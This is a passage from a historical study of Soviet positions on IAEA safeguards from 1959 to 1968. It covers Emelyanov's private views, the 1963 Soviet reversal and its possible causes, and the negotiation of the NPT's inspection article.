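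He was much less strict about power stations. He thought a station supplied to another country needed no control unless that country had a plutonium separation plant. If it had one, inspectors should account for what went into the plant and what came out. At the second meeting he said control was necessary only at separation plants and diffusion plants, which enrich uranium.

He expected most countries to return their used fuel to the supplier because separation plants were so expensive, but he did not make return a condition. The Soviet Union would be prepared to leave the fuel in a country that had no separation plant.

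### Control at the separation plant

The technical idea behind this was sound. Few countries could separate plutonium, so an agency with few inspectors might do better to watch a handful of separation plants than dozens of reactors.

Inspectors at a separation plant see only the fuel that the operator brings to it. Without records from the reactor, they cannot tell whether the operator has sent some of the fuel to a second, secret plant. They also start late if a country runs its reactors for years before building a separation plant.

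Emelyanov had told McCone, as an example of the quantities involved, that the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia were planning a reactor with an electrical output of 70 megawatts. That implies a heat output of 210 to 280 megawatts, and therefore up to 70 to 90 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about ten weapons. Under Emelyanov's rule, nobody would have needed to inspect this reactor as long as Czechoslovakia had no separation plant. If Czechoslovakia had kept the fuel for five years and then built one, the fuel would have contained enough plutonium for up to fifty weapons, with no international record of how much there should be.

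His rule would also have left the agency with almost nothing to do, because it was supplying fuel for reactors and nobody was asking it for a separation plant. The rule would not have affected the Soviet Union either, because Emelyanov was describing third-party inspection. Six weeks earlier, he had told McCone that Soviet plutonium and uranium-235 plants, the kinds of plant where he now thought control necessary, were closed to visitors.

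### India's power station and Emelyanov's authority

At the second meeting Cockcroft raised the case of India, which was about to invite tenders for a nuclear power station. Britain, the United States or the Soviet Union might have to decide whether to attach safeguards. Emelyanov pointed out that India could probably build a station without help from any of them, so it would have to accept safeguards voluntarily. He thought it reasonable, in the context of world disarmament, to ask India to accept controls that were not too onerous. He recalled that people had asked him when he visited India whether atomic energy development could be consistent with freedom.

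Cockcroft later told British officials that Emelyanov did not seem to know that India intended to build a separation plant. By Emelyanov's own test, the power station would have needed control if India had such a plant. He may therefore have been lenient towards India because he did not know about the plan.

Cockcroft and Rabi proposed technical talks among the three countries, preferably in Moscow. Emelyanov agreed but preferred four participants. Cockcroft explained afterwards that the fourth would be France.

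Emelyanov said at both meetings that he was speaking personally and not for his government. Cockcroft doubted that Emelyanov could settle anything on safeguards himself, and did not expect Moscow to send him to detailed talks. But the Foreign Office imagined that the Soviet government must have known of the approach and perhaps wanted to learn more about Western attitudes. Both views could be right, since Moscow could have let him explore the subject without allowing him to agree to anything.

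Cockcroft's notes are a short summary by one Western participant, so they cannot show what Emelyanov told colleagues in Moscow. Emelyanov also had a reason to sound agreeable, because he wanted Western partners for an accelerator, an advanced reactor or a fusion project, and brought up such a project in the same conversation. The notes are better evidence of which arguments he used without a public audience. He repeated the technical complaints that Soviet delegates made in Vienna, but Cockcroft does not record him calling safeguards an instrument of American control.

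### The Soviet experts in February 1960

Three and a half months later the Soviet government had a chance to propose Emelyanov's ideas officially. The working group that drafted the first safeguards rules included experts from all four countries he had wanted to involve, along with Brazil, Czechoslovakia and India. The IAEA names the Soviet experts as V. Lytkin and I. M. Palenykh. Its report on the group's work lists their reservations, nearly all of which they shared with the Czechoslovak experts.

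The Soviet experts took the opposite position to Emelyanov, who had wanted control only at separation and diffusion plants, on the central question of which facilities to control. The draft defined a "principal nuclear facility" to include reactors, separation plants and enrichment plants. The experts wanted the definition to cover only reactors for the time being, because these matched the help the agency was giving, and to let the Board add other plants later.

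| Question | Emelyanov in private, 1959 | Soviet experts, February 1960 | Extension of June 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | No control unless the country can separate plutonium | Included in the rules | Included at any size |
| Separation and enrichment plants | The only places that need control | Left out for now | Still left out |
| Exempt quantities | Decided case by case | Decided case by case | Fixed in advance |

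Other reservations were closer to what Emelyanov had told Cockcroft. The Soviet experts wanted the agency and the state to choose whatever form of records suited both. They also thought a state should only have to inform the agency of changes to a plant's design, without waiting for approval. Emelyanov made much the same objection in 1962, when he complained that the Norwegian physicists had to wait for the Board. The British expert worried instead that the draft already left so many questions open that case-by-case decisions would overburden the Board.

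The chairman had told the group that its draft would not commit any government, so the experts could have tried out Emelyanov's scheme with little risk. They did not, which supports Cockcroft's view of Emelyanov's authority. Emelyanov's acceptance of control in principle may have reflected official policy, since the Soviet Union had signed the Statute, but his plan for where to apply it probably did not.

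### Why London wanted an answer

Britain had a commercial reason to find out what Moscow really thought. The embassy's note said that the government could not promise to keep its safeguards policy unless all the leading suppliers, including the Soviet Union, refrained from large exports of nuclear material without safeguards. The Indian tender was approaching, so Britain wanted to establish the Soviet position fairly soon and proposed confidential talks between two or three experts from each country.

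If every seller imposed the same condition, none of them would lose much business, because the buyer could not avoid it by going elsewhere. But if a laxer supplier won the order, Britain would lose the sale and nobody would inspect the reactor.

The United States had the same problem with uranium, which was in surplus worldwide. The Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department described it in their joint annual report for the year to mid-1959, which the National Security Council's secretary circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. All the major uranium producers outside the communist world except France had indicated that they would join a common front on safeguards if all the others did, but none had yet committed.

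The report described the Soviet position, particularly on safeguards for underdeveloped countries, as "not known at this time". The Soviet Union claimed to supply its own bloc with "no strings attached". In May 1959 it had agreed to provide 50 kg of uranium-235 through the agency, where safeguards would apply, but this was far less than the roughly 5,000 kg the United States had offered.

India showed how a buyer could use the competition. On 28 March 1960 its government replied to an American request for support on safeguards, and the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi (1960) forwarded the text to Washington. India argued that reactors and uranium were now ordinary traded goods. It said that if suppliers attached onerous conditions to uranium, countries with their own deposits would develop them, even at a higher cost. It also argued that a country advanced enough to make a weapon could build its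 own reactors, so controls on equipment would mainly burden less industrial states.

India was willing to accept accounting and inspection for supplies of plutonium and enriched uranium above some reasonable quantity, as an interim measure until all nations came under the same controls. It was right to warn about self-supply. If suppliers, including Moscow, all required safeguards, they could stop buyers from playing one seller against another, but they could not stop them from building their own plants, as India later did. Safeguards could still leave countries that refused them with only that route, which was slower and more expensive than buying.

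### How Western officials read the opposition, 1960 to 1961

The British wanted to explore the Soviet position, but American papers mostly treat it as something to outvote. In June 1960 the State Department sent dozens of embassies a background paper summarising what Soviet-bloc spokesmen had argued in the Board. They had called the safeguards system too onerous and detailed, scientifically questionable, and unfair to countries without nuclear industries, and had wanted separate measures for each project. The paper did not discuss whether Moscow might accept a different system.

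The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the United States Delegation to the Fourth Regular Session* (1961), on the September 1960 Conference, is similar in tone. It states that the Soviet bloc and India attacked safeguards "on the usual grounds" and that American and other speakers effectively countered the Soviet charge of Western control.

The same report describes Soviet conduct that fits Emelyanov's private views better than his public ones. India had drafted the rival Asian resolution, which asked only for a promise of peaceful use when a state received natural uranium. Under it, states would submit accounts for larger supplies of fissionable material and negotiate inspections only for material of weapon strength. The Soviet bloc supported India's effort to get a vote on this text, so it was prepared to back some inspection, provided that inspections were limited to material a state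 could use in a bomb.

Western governments gave this little weight. In December 1960 officials from seven of them met in London to prepare for the Board's final vote on the rules. They considered technical concessions, such as higher thresholds for natural uranium, and the British suggested leaving out thorium as a gesture. They also agreed to vote down any proposal for an open debate, and most preferred not to answer the opponents' arguments in detail. They had enough votes to pass the rules, so they had little need to find out what Moscow would accept.

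### The exchange agreement and the vote of June 1963

The contacts of 1959 led to a memorandum on atomic cooperation, which McCone and Emelyanov signed that November, three weeks after the New York talks. It covered visits and exchanges of information in unclassified fields. The two countries continued the arrangement under their wider exchange agreements. Glenn Seaborg, who had succeeded McCone as chairman, went to Moscow in May 1963 to renew it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *United States-Soviet Union Memorandum on Cooperation in the Field of Atomic Energy* (1963) is dated 21 May and signed by Seaborg and Andranik Petrosyants, who by then headed the Soviet atomic energy committee.

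The memorandum covered reciprocal exchanges and the procedures for them. It mattered as a working channel because the same people handled exchanges and agency business. Rabi talked with Emelyanov about a joint reactor in June 1959 and was discussing safeguards with him by October. A similar conversation in Moscow in 1963 is quite possible, and the Soviet vote came only thirty days after the signing, but the dates alone do not establish a link.

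Seaborg kept a daily journal during these years. In the preface to the *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (1989), he wrote that government reviewers had taken about 1,000 security actions on its 25 volumes and had removed 500 sections or attachments for other agencies to review, some of which were still missing when he published it. Even if the published entries for May 1963 didn't mention safeguards, the subject could still have come up.

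Seaborg's *Office Diary* (1963) records that at a White House meeting on 21 June, he drew President Kennedy's attention to the "very significant and important vote" that the Soviets had cast the day before for safeguards on power reactors. He added that the vote reversed their earlier, very strong position. This contemporaneous entry confirms what is otherwise known mainly from Fischer's later account.

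If Petrosyants had promised Seaborg a change of policy during the Moscow visit in May, Seaborg might have mentioned it when he gave Kennedy the news. The diary entry doesn't mention a promise, but this is only slight evidence against a deal because the entry is a brief summary of a forty-minute meeting.

McCone, now director of the Central Intelligence Agency, was also in the room. Rabi had promised in 1959 to report the New York talks to him, so McCone had probably heard that Emelyanov accepted control in principle. Seaborg nevertheless described the old Soviet position as strong opposition, and the diary does not record McCone or anyone else correcting him. Emelyanov's private remarks had evidently done little to change Washington's view of Soviet policy.

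Seaborg was right to call the Soviet change a reversal on the question of which plants to inspect. Emelyanov had told Cockcroft that a power station needed no control in a country without a separation plant. But in June 1963 the Soviet government voted for rules that covered large power reactors whether or not the country had a separation plant.

Kennedy had called the meeting to prepare for Averell Harriman's mission to the test ban talks in Moscow. Before Seaborg spoke, the group had discussed how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, whether Moscow would press China to give up its weapons programme, and whether to trade away the multilateral force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would join. Harriman thought the test ban was a major political problem for Khrushchev and that one aim of his trip should be to identify that problem. Seaborg's diary does not record anyone offering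 an explanation for the vote in Vienna.

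## Reasons given by Soviet insiders and found in archives

Emelyanov gave the Board no reason for the Soviet change in June 1963, because he claimed that Soviet policy had not changed. Explanations came much later from a Soviet diplomat, a French governor of the agency, and Fischer, who drew on both. These include that Moscow feared a West German bomb, that it regretted helping China towards a bomb, and that the Cuban missile crisis had made it more willing to work with Washington.

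The fullest Soviet account comes from Roland Timerbaev, who joined the Foreign Ministry in the late 1940s and spent 45 years as a diplomat, working largely on arms control. He was the second-ranking member of the Soviet team that negotiated the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Hooper and Rissanen (2007), *Transcript of Interview with Roland Timerbaev*, records his memories as he told them in Vienna on 14 June 2007. Hooper had been a senior safeguards official at the IAEA, and Rissanen was an independent analyst. The interview is part of a series by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, whose web page *A Conversation with Roland Timerbaev* lists it under the NPT's article on safeguards. Only a small part of the conversation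 dealt with the change of 1963.

### The Foreign Ministry and the atomic ministry

Timerbaev said that the Foreign Ministry was more sympathetic to safeguards than other parts of the government. The main resistance came from the ministry that ran the nuclear industry, which he called by its later name, Minatom. Its officials argued that Article XII of the IAEA Statute was enough and that the agency should stop writing detailed procedures. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, rejected this, so the Soviet Union kept taking part in the drafting, but "in a not very active way".

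The atomic ministry's argument would have kept inspection rare in practice, though it sounds like respect for the Statute, whose Article XII gave inspectors sweeping access on paper. Timerbaev pointed out that nobody can apply safeguards without rules on what inspectors may do, how often they come and what the state must report. Without general rules, the Board would have had to negotiate these points for every reactor, as it did over several days for Japan's JRR-3 in January 1959.

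Western papers from the time support this part of his account, since Soviet-bloc spokesmen in the Board and Emelyanov in private both asked for case-by-case decisions. The Soviet choice to help draft the first rules but not vote on them also looks like a compromise between two ministries that disagreed. But "not very active" understates the open Soviet opposition of 1961 and 1962.

Emelyanov, who announced the new policy in 1963, came from the atomic establishment, which had resisted it. Either the atomic ministry had changed its mind or the leadership had overruled it, and Timerbaev did not say which. His account may also favor the Foreign Ministry, where he worked, since it presents the ministry as having been right from the start.

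### Soviet exports without inspectors

Timerbaev traced the Soviet dislike of inspection to the Baruch Plan and said this dislike also shaped Soviet exports. The United States demanded safeguards on the reactors it supplied. The Soviet Union instead asked the buyer for a strong promise not to use the plant for forbidden purposes, and required it to send back the used fuel. Timerbaev thought American firms exported reactors mainly for profit, whereas Moscow mainly wanted influence over its allies and non-aligned countries.

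Taking back used fuel removes the plutonium before the buyer can separate it. The supplier can check the number of fuel elements returned against the number it delivered, and withhold fresh fuel if the buyer keeps any. But used fuel is so hot and radioactive that it has to cool before shipping. If the operator of a 100 MW(th) reactor sent back each year's fuel after a year of cooling, the country could hold up to two years' output at a time, or about 66 kg of plutonium, enough for eight weapons. The operator could also put his own uranium into the reactor and make plutonium that the supplier did not know about.

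Timerbaev's description is hard to reconcile with what Soviet officials said at the time. Emelyanov told Cockcroft in 1959 that the Soviet Union would be willing to leave used fuel in a country that had no separation plant, and Moscow boasted that its aid to allies came without conditions. The Soviet Union may have made return of the fuel a firm condition only later, or only in some agreements.

If the condition applied by 1963, British officials had less reason to fear Soviet competition than they thought. A buyer who went to Moscow to avoid inspectors would have had to surrender his plutonium, which would not have suited India, since it planned to separate its own. Moscow would also have given up little by its vote, because it could keep its own method for its own customers while IAEA inspectors visited Western customers.

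### West Germany

Moscow had no such hold over West Germany, which got its nuclear technology from the West. When Rissanen asked about the Cuban missile crisis, Timerbaev said it had had an effect, and that historians disagreed over whether détente, Germany or Japan had mattered most. He thought several factors had combined but put Germany first. The war had ended less than twenty years before, and he recalled how Russians, like Israelis and others, felt about Germany at the time. Fischer has "no doubt" that Germany was the underlying cause.

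According to Timerbaev, the West German programme was growing very fast in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the country wanted enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as power stations. Fischer reports that in 1958 the United States and EURATOM set a joint target of 1,000 megawatts of electric capacity by the end of 1963. That corresponds to 3,000 to 4,000 MW(th), which could produce up to 1,000 to 1,300 kg of plutonium a year, enough for roughly 120 to 160 weapons. The target covered all six EURATOM states, and the real output would have been lower, especially with enriched fuel. But even a modest West German share would have been enough for many weapons a year if the country had also had a reprocessing plant.

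In the Paris Agreements of 1954, which opened its way into NATO, West Germany renounced the manufacture of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on its own territory. The promise did not cover weapons that an ally might hand over. Timerbaev called the limit to German territory a loophole, because it left Germans free to work on weapons elsewhere. He said that many German scientists went to Brazil and South Africa in those years, but he gave no names. He may have been thinking of a later period, since the safeguards agreement covering West Germany's nuclear exports to Brazil dates from 1976.

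The arrangement that France, West Germany and Italy discussed in 1957 and 1958 would have used this loophole, since making weapons on French soil would not have broken the letter of the 1954 promise. According to Timerbaev, the three countries' defence ministers secretly agreed to build a uranium enrichment plant in France and to make nuclear weapons there. France wanted German enrichment technology. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement after coming to power in 1958. Fischer is more cautious and mentions only "half-secret discussions" among politicians, which suggested that West Germany and Italy might acquire the bomb.

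Timerbaev had learned about the terms at least partly from a French book, so he was not a first-hand witness to them. He himself claimed that Moscow knew about the agreement at the time through its own channels. If it did, the knowledge did not lead it to support safeguards. The Soviet Union voted in June 1958 to shelve the agency's safeguards division and did not change sides for another five years.

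NATO's proposed Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that West Germany would join, was a more current worry in 1963. Timerbaev said that the Russians were "fighting like hell" against it because it might give Germans access to a nuclear weapon. Safeguards could not have prevented that, because the warheads would have come from the American arsenal and the IAEA's inspectors accounted for civil fuel. The force helps to explain why Moscow was so alarmed about West Germany, but inspection addressed a different danger, that West Germany would make a bomb from its own plutonium or uranium.

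The 1963 rules had no direct effect even on that danger, because EURATOM inspected West Germany and the IAEA did not. Sterling Cole, the agency's American Director General, foresaw the damage to its safeguards in 1958 and protested to President Eisenhower about the US agreement with EURATOM. Other Western governments agreed that the Soviet bloc would never permit effective IAEA controls if EURATOM had its own system. Fischer similarly argues that the agreement removed any Soviet incentive to help develop the agency's safeguards.

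However, EURATOM still had its own system in June 1963, and the Soviet Union voted for IAEA controls anyway. Fear of West Germany alone therefore cannot explain both Soviet opposition in 1958 and Soviet support in 1963. Something else must have changed. One possibility is that Moscow had begun to expect a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had unanimously called for one in 1961, in a resolution that Ireland had first proposed three years earlier. Such a treaty would need inspectors, and a well-developed IAEA system would make it harder for West Germany to insist on EURATOM alone. This motive is coherent, but Timerbaev did not say that anyone in Moscow had reasoned this way before the vote. Fischer concedes that in 1963 it was far from certain that the IAEA would ever inspect West Germany.

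Japan, which Timerbaev mentioned only briefly, fits the timing better. It had already asked for IAEA safeguards, and Britain was building a 585 MW(th) power reactor there, at Tokai. That reactor could make up to 192 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 24 weapons, and it was too large for the old rules to cover. The extension was therefore useful in Japan almost at once. Even so, Timerbaev considered Germany more important.

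### China

The Soviet Union had already helped China towards the bomb. Fischer quotes the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, who wrote that Moscow gave the Chinese almost everything they asked for before the two countries fell out. Soviet specialists worked with the engineers building the Chinese bomb, and Soviet laboratories trained Chinese scientists. According to Khrushchev, a prototype bomb was packed for shipment when Moscow cancelled the delivery. China tested its own weapon in October 1964.

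Fischer calls Khrushchev "not always a reliable witness" and treats China as only a possible contributing factor in the Soviet turn toward safeguards. The Khrushchev passage he quotes is about aid to China and does not mention safeguards. Fischer connects the two himself, writing that the Soviet Union "must have become bitterly aware" of what it had done. The connection is plausible, because neither a promise of peaceful use nor the return of fuel can protect a supplier that has passed on the knowledge and the plants to make a bomb.

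The dates fit this explanation less well. In August 1963 the Chinese government announced that Moscow had refused on 20 June 1959 to supply a sample bomb, in breach of an agreement of October 1957. Beijing announced this to embarrass Moscow, so it is not neutral evidence, but Khrushchev also said that the Soviet side cancelled the delivery. Soviet specialists left China in the summer of 1960. If regret over this aid had been enough to change Soviet policy, the change should have come sooner. Instead, the Soviet Union opposed the first safeguards rules in 1960 and 1961 and attacked them again in 1962.

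The public quarrel between the Soviet and Chinese parties was much closer to the vote. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) opens with a Soviet Communist Party statement of 14 July 1963, 24 days after the vote in Vienna, declaring that "the atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle". As long as Moscow hoped to repair relations with Beijing, it had a reason not to side openly with Washington on the control of other countries' nuclear programmes. By the summer of 1963 it had less to lose by doing so. Clemens warns, though, that both sides distorted and exaggerated in these exchanges. The statement also concerned war and peace in general, not the IAEA.

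The IAEA could do nothing about China, which was not a member and would not have admitted its inspectors. Soviet support for safeguards could only have reduced the risk that another country would follow China's path.

Rissanen asked Timerbaev whether China had been a consideration. Timerbaev said he would come back to the point, but moved on to the Irish resolution and never did. He may have forgotten. Later in the interview he gave an example of Soviet caution about mentioning China. During the test ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted to let a party withdraw if a country outside the treaty tested a weapon. Soviet negotiators found the idea interesting but did not want to single out China, so the two sides agreed on a general withdrawal clause that referred to a country's supreme interests. If China had also influenced the vote in Vienna, Soviet diplomats would probably have avoided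 saying so there too.

### The thaw after the Cuban missile crisis

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who represented his country on the Board, attributed the change mainly to the US-Soviet détente that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Fischer cites Goldschmidt's 1980 history of nuclear energy for this view and for what Emelyanov told the Board in June 1963. Goldschmidt is a valuable witness to what Soviet representatives did in Vienna, but he had no inside knowledge of how Moscow made its decision.

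The timing supports him. On 20 June 1963, the day of the vote, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed the agreement to set up the "hotline", a direct communications link between their capitals. The vote, the hotline and the August test ban treaty could all have resulted from the same decision in Moscow to seek limited agreements with Washington.

Earlier Soviet behaviour in the agency had also followed the state of relations with the United States. In 1961 the Conference confirmed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist whom Washington supported, as Director General by 46 votes to 16, with five abstentions. Emelyanov walked out. He said that Moscow would refuse all dealings with Eklund, whose letters he himself would leave unanswered. Fischer links the outburst to poor relations between the superpowers at the time. The hostility soon faded, and Moscow supported Eklund's reappointment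 in 1965.

Détente explains why the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate better than it explains why it chose to cooperate on safeguards rather than, say, the agency's budget. Goldschmidt, who had been a scientific adviser at the UN talks of the 1940s, recalled in the IAEA's bulletin in 1986 that the Soviet Union had made a proposal in 1947 that closely resembled the NPT. If Moscow had long seen some value in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, better relations may have allowed it to act on that interest.

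In a later interview, Timerbaev gave the missile crisis more weight, saying that it changed how leaders in Moscow and Washington thought about the urgency of nuclear arms control (Khlopkov 2017, *Roland Timerbaev*). His emphasis depended on the question, but this does not contradict what he said in 2007, because he was now talking about arms control as a whole. The crisis could have made both governments want agreements, while fear of West Germany could have made Moscow want one on inspection.

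### What the archives can add

No publicly known Soviet document records the 1963 decision. Historians have no minutes of the party leadership's discussion, no exchange between the two ministries and no copy of the instructions Emelyanov received before the vote. Most of the available Soviet evidence concerns earlier years.

The historian David Holloway used Soviet records for *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* and found that Moscow expected the agency to bring it political influence and scientific collaboration. Moscow also wanted close ties between the agency and the United Nations, did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy worldwide, and supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. These aims fit Timerbaev's memory that the Soviet Union was mostly backing other states' objections in the 1950s. If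 Moscow opposed safeguards partly to win other countries' goodwill, it could drop its opposition once it had a stronger reason to want inspection.

A party archive in Moscow holds a summary of a talk that Vyacheslav Molotov, the former foreign minister, gave to the staff of the Soviet mission in Vienna in October 1961 about the General Conference that had just ended and the mission's tasks. The summary shows that internal papers on the agency survive from the years just before the vote, but Molotov gave the talk twenty months before the change.

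Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) draws on the IAEA's own archive in Vienna and on interviews with former officials, including two Directors General. The reviewers in Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), *Roundtable Review 15-24*, praise her extensive use of the archive, which opened gradually, in part because of her work. These sources can show what Soviet governors said and how others reacted, but the reasons for their instructions are in Moscow's files. According to Buns, Roehrlich argues that the agency became a key arena for non-proliferation only when it took on the verification of the NPT. On that view, the 1963 vote mattered less at the time than it appears to in hindsight.

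The main Russian-language history is Timerbaev's *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). In the introduction, Timerbaev explained that he worked from open archives, his own memories and those of his contemporaries. He warned that many documents in Russia and abroad were still secret, and admitted that a writer's experience and ideas often outweigh the wish to be objective.

Timerbaev's agreement with Fischer about West Germany is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two accounts may not be independent. Timerbaev read the draft of Fischer's history and is thanked in its preface for "many invaluable insights". Two years later, Timerbaev thanked Fischer, Holloway and Eklund in his own book. Fischer gives references for the Chinese and détente explanations but none for his statement that Germany was the underlying cause, and he may well have taken it from Timerbaev.

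That one account has weaknesses. Timerbaev was speaking 44 years after the vote, at about 80, and he ended the interview with a joke about his "failing memory". He dated the change loosely to 1963 and 1964 and did not describe any meeting or paper that led to it. He had also spent more than a year of the NPT talks on how to inspect West Germany, which could easily have affected his memory of what Moscow wanted in 1963. But he worked in the ministry that dealt with these questions, and he had no obvious reason to invent a quarrel between ministries.

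*Избранное* (*Selected Works*) (Timerbaev, 2023) includes extracts from the documents and diaries in Timerbaev's personal archive. A diary entry from the summer of 1963 would be better evidence of Soviet motives than anything he said in 2007.

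## Soviet conduct after 1963 and the test of the explanations

No known Soviet document gives the reasons for the vote of June 1963, but Moscow's later behaviour is evidence of what it wanted from inspection. If Moscow changed its position because it feared West Germany, we would expect its diplomats to have gone on to demand inspectors there. If it mainly wanted to please Washington, it had less reason to care which countries the IAEA inspected. Moscow had to show its preferences in the NPT negotiations of 1965 to 1968.

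A different leadership bargained over the treaty, which weakens this evidence. Khrushchev fell from power on 14 October 1964, and although Gromyko stayed on as foreign minister, Soviet aims may have changed between 1963 and 1967.

### The drafts of 1965

The United States presented its first draft in August 1965 to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The draft called for states only to cooperate in applying "IAEA or equivalent international safeguards". The Soviet Union submitted its own draft, which had no article on inspection, to the UN General Assembly in September. That month, its delegates at the IAEA's General Conference voted for the agency's revised safeguards rules.

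The omission counts against the view that Moscow changed sides in 1963 to get inspectors into West Germany. Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that the Soviet government wanted safeguards there and in Japan, and regarded the weak American wording as a serious defect. But he said its first goal was to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to military blocs, so for "tactical reasons" it decided not to "overturn the table" over inspection.

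The American draft banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to individual states but not to groups of states, because Washington still wanted the Multilateral Force, NATO's proposed nuclear fleet. The Soviet draft also banned transfers to military blocs and other groups of states. It made sense for Moscow to put transfers ahead of safeguards, since a country that receives finished warheads from an ally does not need to divert plutonium from its reactors.

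In *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Quester (1972), a political scientist at Cornell University, gave a less flattering account. He thought the Soviet draft was partly meant to bait the West German government. The United States would have kept a veto over the fleet's weapons, so the fleet would have let West Germany block their use but not fire them. He also thought Moscow found it embarrassing to praise inspection after calling it espionage for so long. But he conceded that the Soviet fear had some basis, because State Department officials had hinted that a European body might one day control the fleet without an American veto.

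The order of events supports Timerbaev's explanation. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, reports that Khrushchev's successors soon told Washington that a NATO nuclear force was incompatible with a treaty. In late 1966 the United States gave up the NATO fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted that American weapons could stay in Western Europe in American custody. Drafting of the inspection article began in November or December, almost as soon as the two sides had settled the ban on transfers.

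Even so, the Soviet draft is evidence against the version of the German explanation in which Moscow voted for safeguards in 1963 because it was already planning a treaty with IAEA inspectors. If it had such a plan, its own draft was the natural place to propose them. Moscow may not have had the plan yet, or it may have had one and held it back, as Timerbaev's account implies, but his memory is the only support for that.

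### The Polish and Czechoslovak offer

Soviet interest in inspecting West Germany was public before drafting of the inspection article began. On 22 September 1966, the Czechoslovak delegate, Neumann, told the IAEA's General Conference that his country would place its nuclear plants, including its power stations, under the agency's safeguards on the single condition that West Germany do the same (*Official Record of the One Hundred and Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1967). Poland had made a similar offer at the same session.

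The Soviet delegate, Morokhov, welcomed both offers and asked the Western powers to reciprocate with inspection in the "non-nuclear countries" of NATO, "particularly the Federal Republic of Germany", rather than in the United States or Britain. He called it "absolutely abnormal" that a regional system such as EURATOM should be helping West Germany to make nuclear weapons, but he gave no evidence that it was. Quester dates the Soviet reversal on inspection under the treaty to the end of 1967, but this speech in Vienna shows that Moscow was already arguing for inspection more than a year earlier.

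Morokhov also said that safeguards could make the spread of nuclear weapons harder "to some extent", but that only a treaty could block both direct and indirect access to them. This fits the priorities Timerbaev described, in which inspection was a useful addition to a ban on transfers.

The West German delegate, Pretsch, replied that his country had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954 and had put all its nuclear fuel and plants under EURATOM's inspectors. He hoped that other nations would accept safeguards at least as comprehensive. He called the Polish and Czechoslovak statements "a first step in that direction", but neither accepted nor rejected the offer.

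The offer required Eastern European governments to give up little, since they had no realistic plans for a bomb. In September 1967 the Polish delegate, Billig, estimated before the Conference that even the most basic stockpile would cost 150,000 million zlotys over ten years (IAEA, *One Hundred and Thirteenth Plenary Meeting*, 1968). To pay for it, Poland would have had to cut consumption per head by 4 per cent or investment by 24 per cent.

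By then Hungary had joined the offer, and East Germany, which was not a member of the agency, had sent a statement of support. The Soviet Union had also agreed to build about 4,000 megawatts of nuclear electric capacity in East Germany, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. That implies 12,000 to 16,000 megawatts of thermal capacity, which could produce up to 3,900 to 5,300 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about 500 to 650 weapons. Reactors using enriched fuel would produce less. The offer would therefore eventually have put a large amount of material under inspection.

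Moscow also had its own means of controlling that material. Quester reports that Moscow did not intend its allies to build reprocessing plants and planned to keep their plutonium in the Soviet Union. IAEA inspectors in Czechoslovakia would have seen power stations and used fuel, but the plutonium would have been separated on Soviet territory, where they could not inspect.

The Soviet group's later behaviour suggests that expecting West Germany to refuse was not its only reason for making the offer. The four countries signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature, and their safeguards agreements with the agency came into force in 1972, several years before West Germany admitted IAEA inspectors under the treaty.

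### The bargaining over Article III

Article III of the NPT, which covers inspections, took more than a year to negotiate. The difficulty was the American phrase "or equivalent", which Timerbaev confirmed referred to EURATOM. The phrase would have allowed West Germany to meet its obligations with EURATOM's inspectors alone, and the IAEA would have had no right to check their work.

Some American officials disliked the phrase too. Timerbaev found papers in President Johnson's library in which members of the National Security Council warned that the Russians would create a "SovAtom" and the Arabs an "Arabatom". Fischer records that nearly a decade earlier, when the United States was about to sign its agreement with EURATOM in 1958, the American side had already discussed the danger that other regions would form their own organisations to escape international inspection. Quester adds that Japan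 would have demanded whatever special treatment EURATOM received.

The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left Article III blank. A month later Morokhov told the General Conference that the IAEA's safeguards were the best way to verify the treaty. He described EURATOM as a closed group of states "inspecting and controlling each other".

The Soviet Union was also preparing the agency for the job. At the Board's June 1967 meetings, it had proposed a committee to study how to reorganise the inspectorate for the treaty. It had also asked the secretariat to work out how to safeguard uranium enrichment plants, which Soviet experts had wanted to leave out of the rules for the time being in 1960, and the Board had agreed. Safeguarding these plants served a Soviet purpose in West Germany, which was particularly strong in enrichment technology, though the proposal would have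 applied to any state under safeguards.

Moscow was less willing to pay for this. In the same speech, Morokhov called the proposed 10.4 per cent rise in the agency's budget excessive and said his delegation could not accept it as it stood. Billig, who supported the Soviet proposals on inspection, explained that part of the increase was for safeguards work and more full-time inspectors. Morokhov wanted to take that money from other activities, such as the agency's laboratories.

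Deputies did much of the real bargaining. Timerbaev and his American counterpart, George Bunn, met with one colleague each, sometimes on a yacht. They had no instructions and discussed wordings *ad referendum*, meaning that neither government was bound until it approved the result. Sometimes they presented an agreed text to Washington as a Soviet proposal and to Moscow as an American one. This caused some confusion when Gromyko met the American secretary of state and each attributed the same formula to the other.

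The Americans had the harder task, because they had to persuade West Germany. They sent Vice-President Humphrey and their chief negotiator, William Foster, to Bonn, and kept the Soviet delegation informed. The negotiators finished Article III in January 1968. Four features of the text show who got what:

- Every state without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. The phrase "or equivalent" disappeared, as Moscow wanted.
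- States could negotiate that agreement "either individually or together with other states". The EURATOM countries could therefore negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors.
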